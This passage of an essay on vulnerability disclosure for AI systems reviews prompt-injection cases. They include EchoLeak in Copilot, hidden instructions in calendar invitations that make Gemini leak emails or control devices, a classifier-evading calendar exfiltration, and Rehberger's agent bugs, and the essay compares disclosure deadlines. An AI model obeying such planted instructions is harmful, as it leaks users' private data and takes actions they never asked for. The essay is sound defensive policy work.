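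Microsoft can fairly say it fixed EchoLeak, one particular route for getting data out of Copilot, but prompt injection remains a problem. Gruss argued that agents will stay vulnerable until someone redesigns them, because they handle trusted and untrusted text in the same "thought process". His company, Aim, sells protection for AI agents, so he had a commercial reason to sound alarmed. IPA has no such interest, but it also considered the flaw behind EchoLeak a general problem of generative AI and expected similar cases.

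Aim kept quiet until Microsoft had finished, even though 90 days had passed. Aim hoped other companies with similar vulnerabilities would "wake up" when they read the research. Waiting protected Copilot's users, but it also meant those companies heard about the problem up to five months after Microsoft did.

### Calendar invitations and Gemini

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) reported similar attacks on Google's Gemini assistants on 22 February 2025. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, they hid instructions in calendar invitations, email subjects and shared documents. When the user later asked Gemini about the day's meetings, for example, Gemini read the invitation and could follow the hidden instructions. The 14 attacks they demonstrated on their own accounts included making Gemini delete calendar events, leak emails, start a video call, open the windows of a flat and switch on the boiler.

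Nassi and colleagues submitted their report through Google's bounty programme and also wrote to a few Google employees they thought relevant. Google asked for 90 days, which would have ended on 23 May. On 26 June, day 124, it sent a statement for the paper listing the mitigations it had deployed. *Gemini AI Compromised Through Malicious Calendar Invites, Researchers Warn* (Constantinescu, 2025) covered the published study on 8 August, day 167, after nearly twice the period Google had requested.

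Google had added more requests for confirmation before sensitive actions, stricter handling of web addresses, and classifiers that detect injected instructions. These are all mitigations. The confirmations are probably the most dependable, because software can require one before opening a window, regardless of the model's input. But they work only if the user notices that something is wrong.

Nassi and colleagues suggested several other protections. One is to run each request twice, with and without the outside text, and ask the user to confirm if the resulting actions differ. Another is to stop the assistant from starting any new tool after it has read outside text. They rated 73% of the threats high to critical and estimated that combining such measures would reduce all of them to medium or lower.

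That estimate is a judgement about how much effort an attacker would need, and it wasn't tested against a protected system. It is based on the assumption that an attacker would need expert knowledge, a cluster of specialised processors, details of the safeguards and perhaps several months. Running requests twice would also roughly double the computing needed, and the two runs will often differ for good reasons, as with the meeting that moved to Thursday.

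Less than six months after the study came out, another calendar attack on Gemini became public. TechBriefly's *Google patches critical Gemini flaw that turned invites into attack vectors* (2026) describes the attack, which the security company Miggo found. The instructions in a malicious invitation did nothing until the user asked about their schedule. Gemini then created a new calendar event with a summary of private meetings in its description. In many companies, the people invited to an event can read its description, and the attacker could be one of them.

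Miggo noted that Google uses a separate model to detect malicious prompts. The attack got past it because the instructions looked harmless. Each one probably was harmless on its own, since people ask assistants to summarize meetings and create events every day.

Google had patched this vulnerability too by 21 January 2026. The case illustrates why blocking one way out at a time takes so long. Stricter handling of web addresses doesn't stop data from leaving through a calendar, and any feature that writes where someone else can read may also let data out. A company can list such features and put a check on each, but it has to do this again whenever it adds another.

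### Rehberger's month of reports

EchoLeak and the Gemini attacks involved two very large companies that took the reports seriously. The experience of Johann Rehberger, an independent researcher, covers more vendors and is less encouraging. He spent August 2025 publishing vulnerabilities in AI agents, mainly programming assistants. His closing post, *Wrap Up*, lists 29 entries on products including ChatGPT, Claude Code, GitHub Copilot, Google's Jules, Amazon Q Developer, Cursor, Devin and Windsurf. Willison (2025), in *The Summer of Johann*, called the series "fantastic and horrifying" because people had known about such attacks for almost three years.

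Rehberger wrote in *The Month of AI Bugs 2025*, on his blog Embrace the Red, that he found vulnerabilities in every programming agent he reviewed and reported them to the vendors. Many vendors fixed them quickly, some within days. Others ignored his reports for months, a few stopped answering, and some vulnerabilities were still unfixed when the series began. He thought some vendors didn't know how to deal with prompt injection, yet kept giving their agents riskier abilities.

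Several products shared the same weaknesses. Twelve of the 29 titles are about leaks of data or secrets. Claude Code and Amazon Q Developer could both leak data through DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses. Jules, Amp Code and Amazon Q Developer were vulnerable to instructions that people can't see on the screen. According to Rehberger's title for Amp Code, its maker had fixed the problem, which suggests that the others could too. Even after such a fix, a visible injection in the same file might still work.

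The list also includes an ordinary programming error. Anthropic's Filesystem MCP Server, which gives models access to selected folders, didn't check file paths properly and so allowed access outside those folders. Programmers have been fixing mistakes like that for decades, and a normal deadline suits such errors.

| Case | Notice to repair | Notice to publication | What the vendor changed |
|---|---|---|---|
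| EchoLeak | 90 to 150 days | 131 to 161 days | Handling of links and images, and possibly of outside messages |
| Gemini invitations | At most 124 days | At most 167 days | Confirmations, web addresses and classifiers |
| Rehberger's series | A few days for some vendors, no repair after months from others | Varied | Varied by product |

OpenAI blocked Dropbox's variant of the training-data attack in five days. Microsoft and Google needed longer for their fixes. A filter on repeated text affects one service, while an office assistant connects to email, documents, chat and calendars, each with its own engineers. Neither company claimed to have separated instructions from data inside its model, so they used the extra time to improve mitigations.

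Rehberger published partly to put pressure on vendors. On the series' website, *The Month of AI Bugs*, he described unresponsive vendors as one of his subjects and hoped that publicity would make them act. This can work when vendors are able to act, as most of these were. They could restrict which commands their agents run without approval, or block unusual network connections, without waiting for a better language model.

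### A vulnerability without a vendor

CERT/CC's note VU#425163, on models trained with gradient descent, concerns a flaw for which no single company could have received a private report. CERT/CC published it on 19 March 2020. If a classifier f trained this way gives a photograph x the label y, an attacker can find a slightly different photograph x′ such that:

- the difference between x and x′ is smaller than some small amount ε
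- f(x′) is a different label, which the attacker can choose.

Researchers call x′ an adversarial example. Finding one could take from seconds to weeks on ordinary computers, depending largely on how much the attacker knew about the model. In CERT/CC's examples, an attacker could choose what speech recognition software transcribed, and a pair of spectacle frames could make face recognition software identify someone as another person. In 2019, researchers used stickers on a closed road to make Tesla's driver-assistance system change lanes.

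Prompt injection and adversarial examples don't have identical causes, but their defences have the same limit. Developers can add adversarial examples to the training data, which makes attacks much harder but doesn't guarantee protection. In 2020, CERT/CC considered this the only well-tested defence. Cleaning up inputs before the model processes them, or hiding the information attackers use to search for adversarial examples, stops working once the attacker knows about the defence.

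CERT/CC notified no vendors, and an embargo would have been pointless anyway because the attacks were already public. Spring and colleagues trace published work on attacking machine-learning algorithms back to 2004, about 16 years before CERT/CC's note. A company that uses an affected classifier can still take precautions, such as having a guard watch a face-recognition gate, but only if it knows they are needed.

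The standard severity scale, CVSS, is poorly suited to such a flaw. Spring and colleagues tried to score VU#425163 and got 10.0, the maximum, because the reasonable worst case for an algorithm includes a car crash. They thought this was out of line with the scores of other vulnerabilities and suspected a problem with the scale. The published note lists a score of 0, and all the fields used to calculate it are blank.

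### Are these vulnerabilities at all?

NVIDIA, a chip maker that also releases AI models, argues in *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* that most weaknesses of this sort aren't vulnerabilities of a model. It describes a model as a mathematical system that turns inputs into outputs. When a model mislabels an altered photograph or repeats a memorized passage, it is applying its parameters as trained. NVIDIA locates the vulnerability in the application that let an attacker send such inputs or let the output do harm, and would therefore assign any CVE number to the application.

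Before giving a model a vulnerability number, NVIDIA would ask whether the model failed at its intended function in a way that broke a security guarantee, and whether the problem is specific enough to that model that a number would help users find and repair it. NVIDIA thinks the answer to both is nearly always no. It makes one exception, for a model that someone has deliberately poisoned during training so that a hidden trigger changes its behaviour, because users can identify that file and stop using it.

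The second question is a good one, because an administrator couldn't tell from a CVE number covering every language model which product to update. EchoLeak also fits NVIDIA's view quite well, since its CVE number refers to Copilot, where Microsoft made the repairs.

The first question is weaker because it depends on what the designers intended. CERT/CC defines a vulnerability by its outcome, a violated security policy, even if a design decision caused it. The processors affected by Spectre were working as designed, yet Spectre received CVE numbers. If a stranger's email can make an assistant send out confidential files, that violates the employer's security policy, whatever the model's designers intended.

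How dangerous a flaw is also depends on where people use the system. Spring and colleagues repeat an argument by their co-author Allen Householder that buildings had no aircraft-related vulnerabilities before aircraft existed. Likewise, a sticker on a stop sign posed no threat to machine learning systems until cars began using them to read signs. A model that was harmless as a writing aid can become dangerous when a company connects it to a bank account, even if its weights don't change.

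The official rules allow either view. Spring and colleagues explain that the CVE programme has no strict definition of a vulnerability. Under the rules in force in 2020, an issue had to count as one if the product's owner considered it one, and should count if it violated the product's security policy. They suggested that a classifier's policy could set an acceptable error rate, which an attacker would violate by supplying inputs that would otherwise be rare. They conceded that security analysts would find a probabilistic policy difficult to work with.

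*There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection* agrees with NVIDIA that an injection isn't a vulnerability to patch, but for a different reason. It argues that prompt injection results from a tradeoff between power and risk that the vendor made for its users, and that each successful injection demonstrates this tradeoff. It says users need to know how much risk they are accepting, and that a vendor hides this from them by announcing a "fix". But it accepts that vendors can make risky choices without realising it, and that disclosure is useful when it concerns how an agent is built.

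NVIDIA also relies on the comparison that David C warns against, likening an attacked model to a database that works as designed while a careless application passes it malicious queries. The application's programmer can solve the database problem completely with parameterised queries. Someone who builds an application on a language model has no complete fix, though they can filter inputs, with mixed results, or limit what the model can do. If the builder has sole responsibility, they must therefore make up for a weakness that only the model's developer could reduce at its source.

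The argument is weakest for models with released weights. NVIDIA expects the application to control access and detect malicious queries, but someone who downloads a model and jailbreaks it at home is also running the application. So nobody else can add a filter, and under NVIDIA's rule there would be no product to assign a CVE number to.

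## What disclosure rule suits an architectural flaw

Someone who reports an architectural flaw often knows from the start that the provider won't remove it before the publication date. The provider may still be able to block the reported attack, and customers may be able to protect themselves if somebody warns them. A rule for these flaws therefore has to cover what the finder publishes as well as when.

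A finder could publish on a fixed date whether or not the provider has fixed the flaw, or postpone the date while the provider makes progress. The finder could also set separate deadlines for a mitigation and a redesign, publish in stages, or publish everything immediately.

| Rule | People it protects | People it leaves exposed | Pressure on the provider | How someone could abuse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
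| Fixed deadline | Customers of slow providers, who get a warning by a known date | Anyone who can't avoid a flaw that still works on that date | Strong and predictable | The provider blocks only the reported example |
| Extension while progress continues | People who couldn't act on a warning | People who could have acted on one | Weak, unless someone checks the progress | The provider reports progress for years |
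| Separate deadlines | Users of the current product, through an early mitigation | Users attacked with a variant that the mitigation misses | Strong at first, weaker during the redesign | The provider offers a cheap filter as the mitigation |
| Staged publication | Customers who can switch off a feature | Users of products in which a hint is enough to find the flaw | Moderate, but it starts early | The finder advertises a weak result that nobody can check |
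| Immediate publication | Customers who can act the same day | Everyone else, until a mitigation arrives | Strongest | The finder publishes for attention |

### A fixed date

Google Project Zero (2019) makes the best case for a uniform deadline. It acknowledges in its FAQ that old designs and procedures can make it very hard for hardware companies to produce patches in time. It gives them the same deadline anyway, because it thinks that they can mitigate such problems in a reasonable time and that the deadline has made them invest more in security. A provider's estimate of what is possible depends partly on how much it wants to spend, and a publication date can make it willing to spend more.

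The newer Full X policy gives another reason to set the disclosure date in advance, and it applies especially well to architectural flaws. According to Help Net Security, Project Zero and a vendor often went back and forth several times before agreeing on whether a bug was fixed. Vendors have also begun to try remedies other than patches, such as temporarily disabling part of a program, which makes this harder to judge. Project Zero will still say publicly whether a vulnerability remains unfixed, but this no longer affects the date. With prompt injection, a finder and a provider could argue for months about whether a new classifier counts as a fix, but if the date is set in advance, they don't have to agree before publication.

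However, Project Zero's reassurance about unfixed vulnerabilities doesn't apply to architectural flaws. Project Zero says users are exposed only briefly because a patch usually arrives soon after a missed deadline, but a redesign may arrive a year later, or never. Attackers may also be able to use a working prompt injection as published, unlike most of what Project Zero publishes. A fixed date is therefore reasonable for an architectural flaw only if the finder decides separately how much to reveal on that date.

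### More time for hard repairs

CERT/CC is the best advocate of flexible disclosure dates. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* extends the usual 45 days for changes to standards or to the core of an operating system. Its *Disclosure Timing* also accepts delay when a vendor isn't ready but is working in good faith, and when the flaw affects safety-critical systems. CERT/CC declines to say whether 45 days is enough or three years is too long, because complicated cases involving many companies take longer.

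To get this extra time, a vendor has to convince both CERT/CC and the finder, because CERT/CC sets its own publication date in the interest of the whole community and leaves finders free to publish at any time. If the vendor disagrees with CERT/CC's assessment, CERT/CC publishes the vendor's statement too.

When Anthropic reports vulnerabilities in other companies' software, it sets no limit on the extra time it allows for exceptionally complex repairs and specification changes. But Anthropic, as the finder, decides whether to grant that time, so the company that wants it can't extend its own deadline. A researcher who reports a flaw to Anthropic could fairly offer the same terms, with 14 extra days if a repair is under way and a longer extension only for a stated reason.

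A provider can nearly always show some progress on an architectural flaw. If each new model resists slightly more injections than the last, the provider can truthfully report progress for ten years. Progress should therefore mean making a specific change by a set date. The extension should also end if attackers start using the flaw or the provider denies that it exists. CERT/CC lists both as reasons to publish early.

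### A mitigation now and a redesign later

*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025), a paper on how security teams should test AI systems, supports treating mitigation and redesign separately. It notes that many of the best-known AI vulnerabilities have no known fix, and recommends documenting ways to mitigate them other than patching. It also gives a reason to pursue redesign. The internet still depends on BGP, an old, insecure system for routing traffic between networks, but AI products are newer, so companies can still standardise on safer designs before everyone depends on the unsafe ones.

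A finder could allow 30 days for a mitigation and perhaps 180 for a redesign. Judging by the dated cases, 30 days is usually enough to mitigate a flaw in a hosted model. On day 30 the finder would publish a warning and describe the mitigation, or say that there isn't one. Anthropic already accepts a mitigation in place of a patch under its seven-day deadline for vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting.

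The later deadline is harder to enforce because the warning will draw most of the publicity. The finder can keep some pressure on the provider by announcing in advance that the final publication will assess the redesign and include working examples if it is safe to release them. Some flaws, such as memorized training data, may have no redesign to wait for. For these, the provider should say publicly by the later date whether it will withdraw the affected feature or keep it and accept the risk permanently.

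A provider could meet the early deadline with a filter that catches only the reported wording. To prevent this, the finder should say in the first report that the mitigation must also stop reworded versions of the attack, and then test some once the mitigation is in place.

### Existence, class and working details

A staged publication could start with a public notice like Project Zero's. Willis called these notices "an alert, not a blueprint", but accepted that they would bring unwelcome attention to vendors that have no other companies waiting for their patches. Model providers usually do have businesses that build products on their models and may need to prepare changes of their own.

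Knowing the class of flaw helps ordinary users more than knowing only that ChatGPT has a vulnerability somewhere. If users know that an assistant can leak files after reading a malicious email, they can disconnect their email. Attackers already know about prompt injection and will probably try it on every assistant, so they learn less from the announcement than users do.

CERT/CC and Google Project Zero largely disagree about whether early hints help attackers, and neither gives figures. CERT/CC's advice on partial information is "Don't tease." In its experience, a skilled person who knows only that some feature has a vulnerability can find it. Project Zero's FAQ says attackers gain nothing useful from hearing that someone has reported a vulnerability in Android's media server.

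They may both be right about different flaws. Finding a memory error in a media server can take weeks even for someone who knows it is there, while an attacker can try dozens of malicious emails in an afternoon. Hints are therefore more dangerous for AI products than for the software Project Zero mostly examines. The finder should name only the product at first, and add the class of flaw once the provider has blocked the reported attack or the mitigation deadline has passed.

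Staged publication also lets a finder attract attention for months with a claim that nobody can check. A coordinator or an independent researcher should confirm the result before the finder announces it.

### Bargury's case against private reports

In *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection* (April 2025), the security researcher Michael Bargury argues that prompt injections should be treated like malware, because blocking individual prompts creates only an "illusion of security". General-purpose operating systems will always be able to run malicious programs, so nobody reports each new one privately to Microsoft or Apple. Security specialists instead publish a hash of the file as soon as they can, so that everyone can recognise it. Bargury also thinks organisations need vivid examples of what can go wrong before they can decide how much risk to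 accept.

The comparison with malware supports his argument less than he wants. Attackers often already have the malware that specialists identify, whereas a researcher may be the only person who knows a new prompt injection. A hash also identifies a program without containing it. The closest equivalent for prompt injection would be a description that helps defenders recognise an attack without giving anyone a working copy.

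Private reports have also made particular products safer without removing the class of flaw. After Microsoft repaired EchoLeak and Google changed Gemini, both models could still follow injected text, but an attacker who copied the published emails or invitations would have had less success than before the fixes.

Products with the same design can also differ in how dangerous they are. OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* describes a weakness in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), Anthropic's open standard for connecting models to tools. OX traced more than ten high-severity or critical CVEs in separate products to the way MCP lets software run commands. Among the programming tools it tested, only Windsurf could be attacked without any action by the user. The other tools required such an action, so Windsurf's maker could probably require one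 too without waiting for a new protocol.

Bargury's position allows for reports like these, since he accepts disclosure about how an agent is built. The remaining dispute is mainly about yet another injection against a product whose weakness is already well known, and Bargury is right that a 90-day embargo achieves very little in that case. Private notice is worthwhile if the report would point the provider to something it could change in the product.

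SecurityWeek reported that OpenAI pays up to $7,500 for reports of serious, consistently reproducible problems in its agents, provided the reports include clear recommendations for mitigating them.

Another argument for immediate publication is that vulnerabilities no longer stay secret for long. In April 2026, a contributor to a mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026) was "sorely tempted" to assume that others could easily find any vulnerability discovered with a language model, and saw little point in an embargo for such vulnerabilities. Google says its bounty programme now gets 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023. It doesn't say how much total reports grew, so this isn't a rediscovery rate, but it suggests that more people are finding the same things.

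Even so, others need some time to find the same flaw, as participants in the mailing-list discussion acknowledged. OpenAI blocked Dropbox's attack in five days. If a provider can act that quickly, a one-week embargo is useful even when everyone expects the flaw to become known within a month.

### Coordinated flaw disclosure

Cattell and colleagues propose coordinated flaw disclosure (CFD), in which the provider's documentation largely determines what counts as a flaw. The provider publishes a model card, a document that states the model's intent (what it is for and how well it should perform) and its scope (its limits and known problems). A finder reports a flaw by submitting examples of output that violate the card. The provider checks whether the examples support the report, then accepts or rejects it. If the provider rejects the report, the finder can appeal to an independent panel, which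 can examine confidential data that the provider won't show the finder.

Coordinated Flaw Disclosure (CFD) sets no deadline in days, although Cattell and colleagues describe 90 days, the notice OpenAI received before the training-data paper was published, as standard practice. The closest thing to a time limit in CFD is a rule that lets a provider exclude from scope a known problem that it doesn't intend, or isn't able, to resolve within the next year. The model card distinguishes fundamental flaws that nobody can correct from flaws that may take several years to fix.

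For an architectural flaw, the unusual result is that the public learns about the class of flaw immediately, from the model card, while reports of individual examples may be out of scope. One proposed entry warns customers not to use an image model for sensitive applications because altered images can fool it. Another says that a malware detector has a known weakness that its maker has no plans to mitigate. Customers would learn more from these entries than they usually do under a private embargo.

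A provider could avoid difficult reports by excluding every hard problem. CFD limits this in two ways. The card has to cover the whole system, so if a company adds a filter and claims that its assistant resists injected text, a way around the filter becomes reportable. For general-purpose models, a "common use" clause can also bring a use the developer didn't plan for into scope if enough people adopt it. The panel can then recommend an interim mitigation, or public disclosure if the potential harm is serious enough.

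The panel would need deadlines. Otherwise a provider could reject a report, wait for the appeal and gain months of secrecy whatever the outcome. The simplest solution is to keep the original publication date during an appeal unless the panel changes it. Exclusions should also expire after a year, so the provider has to explain why it still can't solve the problem.

### Who decides that a flaw is architectural

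A provider gains time by calling a flaw architectural, and avoids having to repair it by calling the behaviour intended. Tech Newsday's *Researchers warn Anthropic protocol flaw could expose up to 200,000 servers* (2026) reported that the OX researchers raised the MCP problem several times from November 2025. Anthropic declined to change the protocol and described the behaviour as "expected".

According to OX Security, Anthropic considered the design a secure default and said developers were responsible for checking the commands their products run. OX replied that Anthropic could protect many products at once by adding a list of permitted commands to its official development kits. By OX's account, the two companies seem to agree on how the software behaves but disagree about who should change it. More secrecy wouldn't have helped, since Anthropic wasn't planning a redesign and the developers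 it considered responsible couldn't act on the problem until they knew about it.

A provider that asks for extra time should therefore have to explain which property of the design causes the flaw and why changing one feature wouldn't remove it. The finder can often check this explanation by rewording the attack or trying another route after the provider blocks the first. Success on other companies' models is also useful evidence, but as with the Inception jailbreak, it can't establish whether the flaw is architectural.

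The provider should also have an interim mitigation in place and report how often the attack and its variants succeeded before and after the mitigation. For the redesign, it should give dated milestones that an outsider can verify, such as "From 1 March, the assistant will ask before sending data outside the company", rather than general promises such as "continued investment in robustness".

Notice to customers may be the most valuable evidence that a flaw is as deep as the provider claims, because the provider has reason to avoid giving it. A provider that had to tell customers about a flaw to get 90 more days would be less likely to exaggerate its depth. The notice can leave out the attack method, but it should identify the affected feature and explain how to switch it off.

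When a provider says a flaw is architectural, the finder should notify other providers, because their models probably have it too if the claim is true. Longpre and colleagues found that only eight of the 12 reporting systems they compared coordinate with other organisations. FLARE-AI can send one report to several developers and coordinators, which would also start the disclosure period on the same date for all of them.

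The finder can judge the evidence first and, if the provider disagrees, ask a coordinator. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest a procedure for severity disputes that would also work here. An independent expert would hear the appeal, and a developer could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval. The developer would have to include the number of times it did so in its published statistics. The original date should stand until someone other than the provider accepts the claim.

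### Details to withhold permanently

Finders should not publish a working jailbreak that provides serious help with biological or chemical weapons, even after a disclosure deadline passes. Google Project Zero defends releasing demonstration code mainly by arguing that attackers still have a lot of work to do. That argument doesn't apply to a prompt that anyone can paste into a chatbot. Demonstration code also helps defenders test repairs, but the people who need to test repairs to a hosted model work for its provider, and the finder can send them the prompt privately.

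Some people who want such prompts are dangerous. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members to use jailbreaks for troubleshooting weapons and designing explosives.

Even after a repair, the prompt may still work on another company's model or on released weights, so the finder should permanently withhold the full prompt and the harmful output. The finder can still publish the affected model and version, the general subject, the success rate, the dates of the report and the repair, and whether the attack still works. The description of the method may have to be vague, because if a jailbreak combines several public techniques, a list of them may be all an attacker needs.

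Readers then have to trust a result they can't reproduce. It would help if the finder published a hash of the full report on the day they sent it to the provider. It would also help if an independent tester saw the attack work and could later say publicly whether the finder's summary was accurate.

This exception should stay narrow, or providers will use it for any flaw that embarrasses them. It applies when the model's output could help someone cause mass harm and the victims couldn't protect themselves. A prompt injection that leaks email doesn't qualify. Once the affected companies have blocked it, other developers can use the working example to test their own assistants.

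### An invented case from day 0 to day 180

Suppose a company sells an office assistant that reads email, files and calendars. The company, the flaw and all the dates here are invented.

- **Day 0:** A researcher reports that hidden text in an email can make the assistant copy part of a private file into a web address. The assistant loads a preview of that address automatically, which sends the data to the attacker.
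- **Day 20:** The company blocks previews of outside addresses. It says the underlying flaw is architectural and asks for 180 days in total.
- **Day 45:** The researcher discovers that the same trick can put the data into a calendar invitation addressed to the attacker, and reports it that day.
- **Day 70:** The company makes the assistant ask for confirmation before it invites anyone outside the customer's organisation.
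- **Day 135:** The company finishes a prototype of a redesigned assistant, 15 days late.
- **Day 180:** The redesigned assistant reaches all customers. The model that reads outside email can no longer use any tools.

The next table shows what the researcher would publish under each rule. The last column counts the days on which a published attack would still have worked.

| Rule | What the researcher publishes | Users can first protect themselves | Days a published attack works |
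|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed deadline of 90 days | Day 90: everything, including working emails for both attacks | Day 90 | 0 |
| Extension while progress continues | Day 180: everything | Day 180 | 0 |
| Separate deadlines of 30 and 180 days | Day 30: a warning and the preview block. Day 75: the same for calendars. Day 180: working emails and an assessment of the redesign | Day 30 | 0 |
| Staged publication | Day 7: the product and the dates. Day 30: the class of flaw and how to disconnect email. Day 90: working emails | Day 30 | 0 |
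| Immediate publication | Day 0: the preview attack. Day 45: the calendar attack | Day 0 | 45 |

The 45 days under immediate publication consist of 20 for the preview attack and 25 for the calendar attack. Publicity might have made the company act faster, so the real number could be lower. Users who read the news could also have disconnected their email on day 0, though most probably wouldn't have seen it.

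Under the extension rule, customers hear nothing about the flaw for six months, even though the company acts in good faith throughout. A stricter researcher would have required the prototype by day 120 and published when it didn't arrive.

A 30-day fixed deadline, which Project Zero will use from 2028, does surprisingly well. The researcher would publish the preview attack on day 30 and the calendar attack on day 75, each after the company had blocked it. But the company would have blocked the calendar attack only five days before publication. If it had needed until day 85 to add the confirmation, the working email would have been public for ten days by then.

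The best plan here combines the separate deadlines with staged publication. When the company calls the flaw architectural on day 20, the researcher notifies the makers of similar assistants. The researcher then warns users on day 30 and again on day 75, whether or not the company has a mitigation ready. The researcher can publish the working emails on day 90, because by then the company has blocked both attacks and the other makers have had 70 days to check their own products. If either attack still worked on day 90, the researcher could publish everything else and hold the emails until day 180 at the latest. On day 180 the researcher tests the redesign and reports that the model still obeys injected text but can no longer send anything out.
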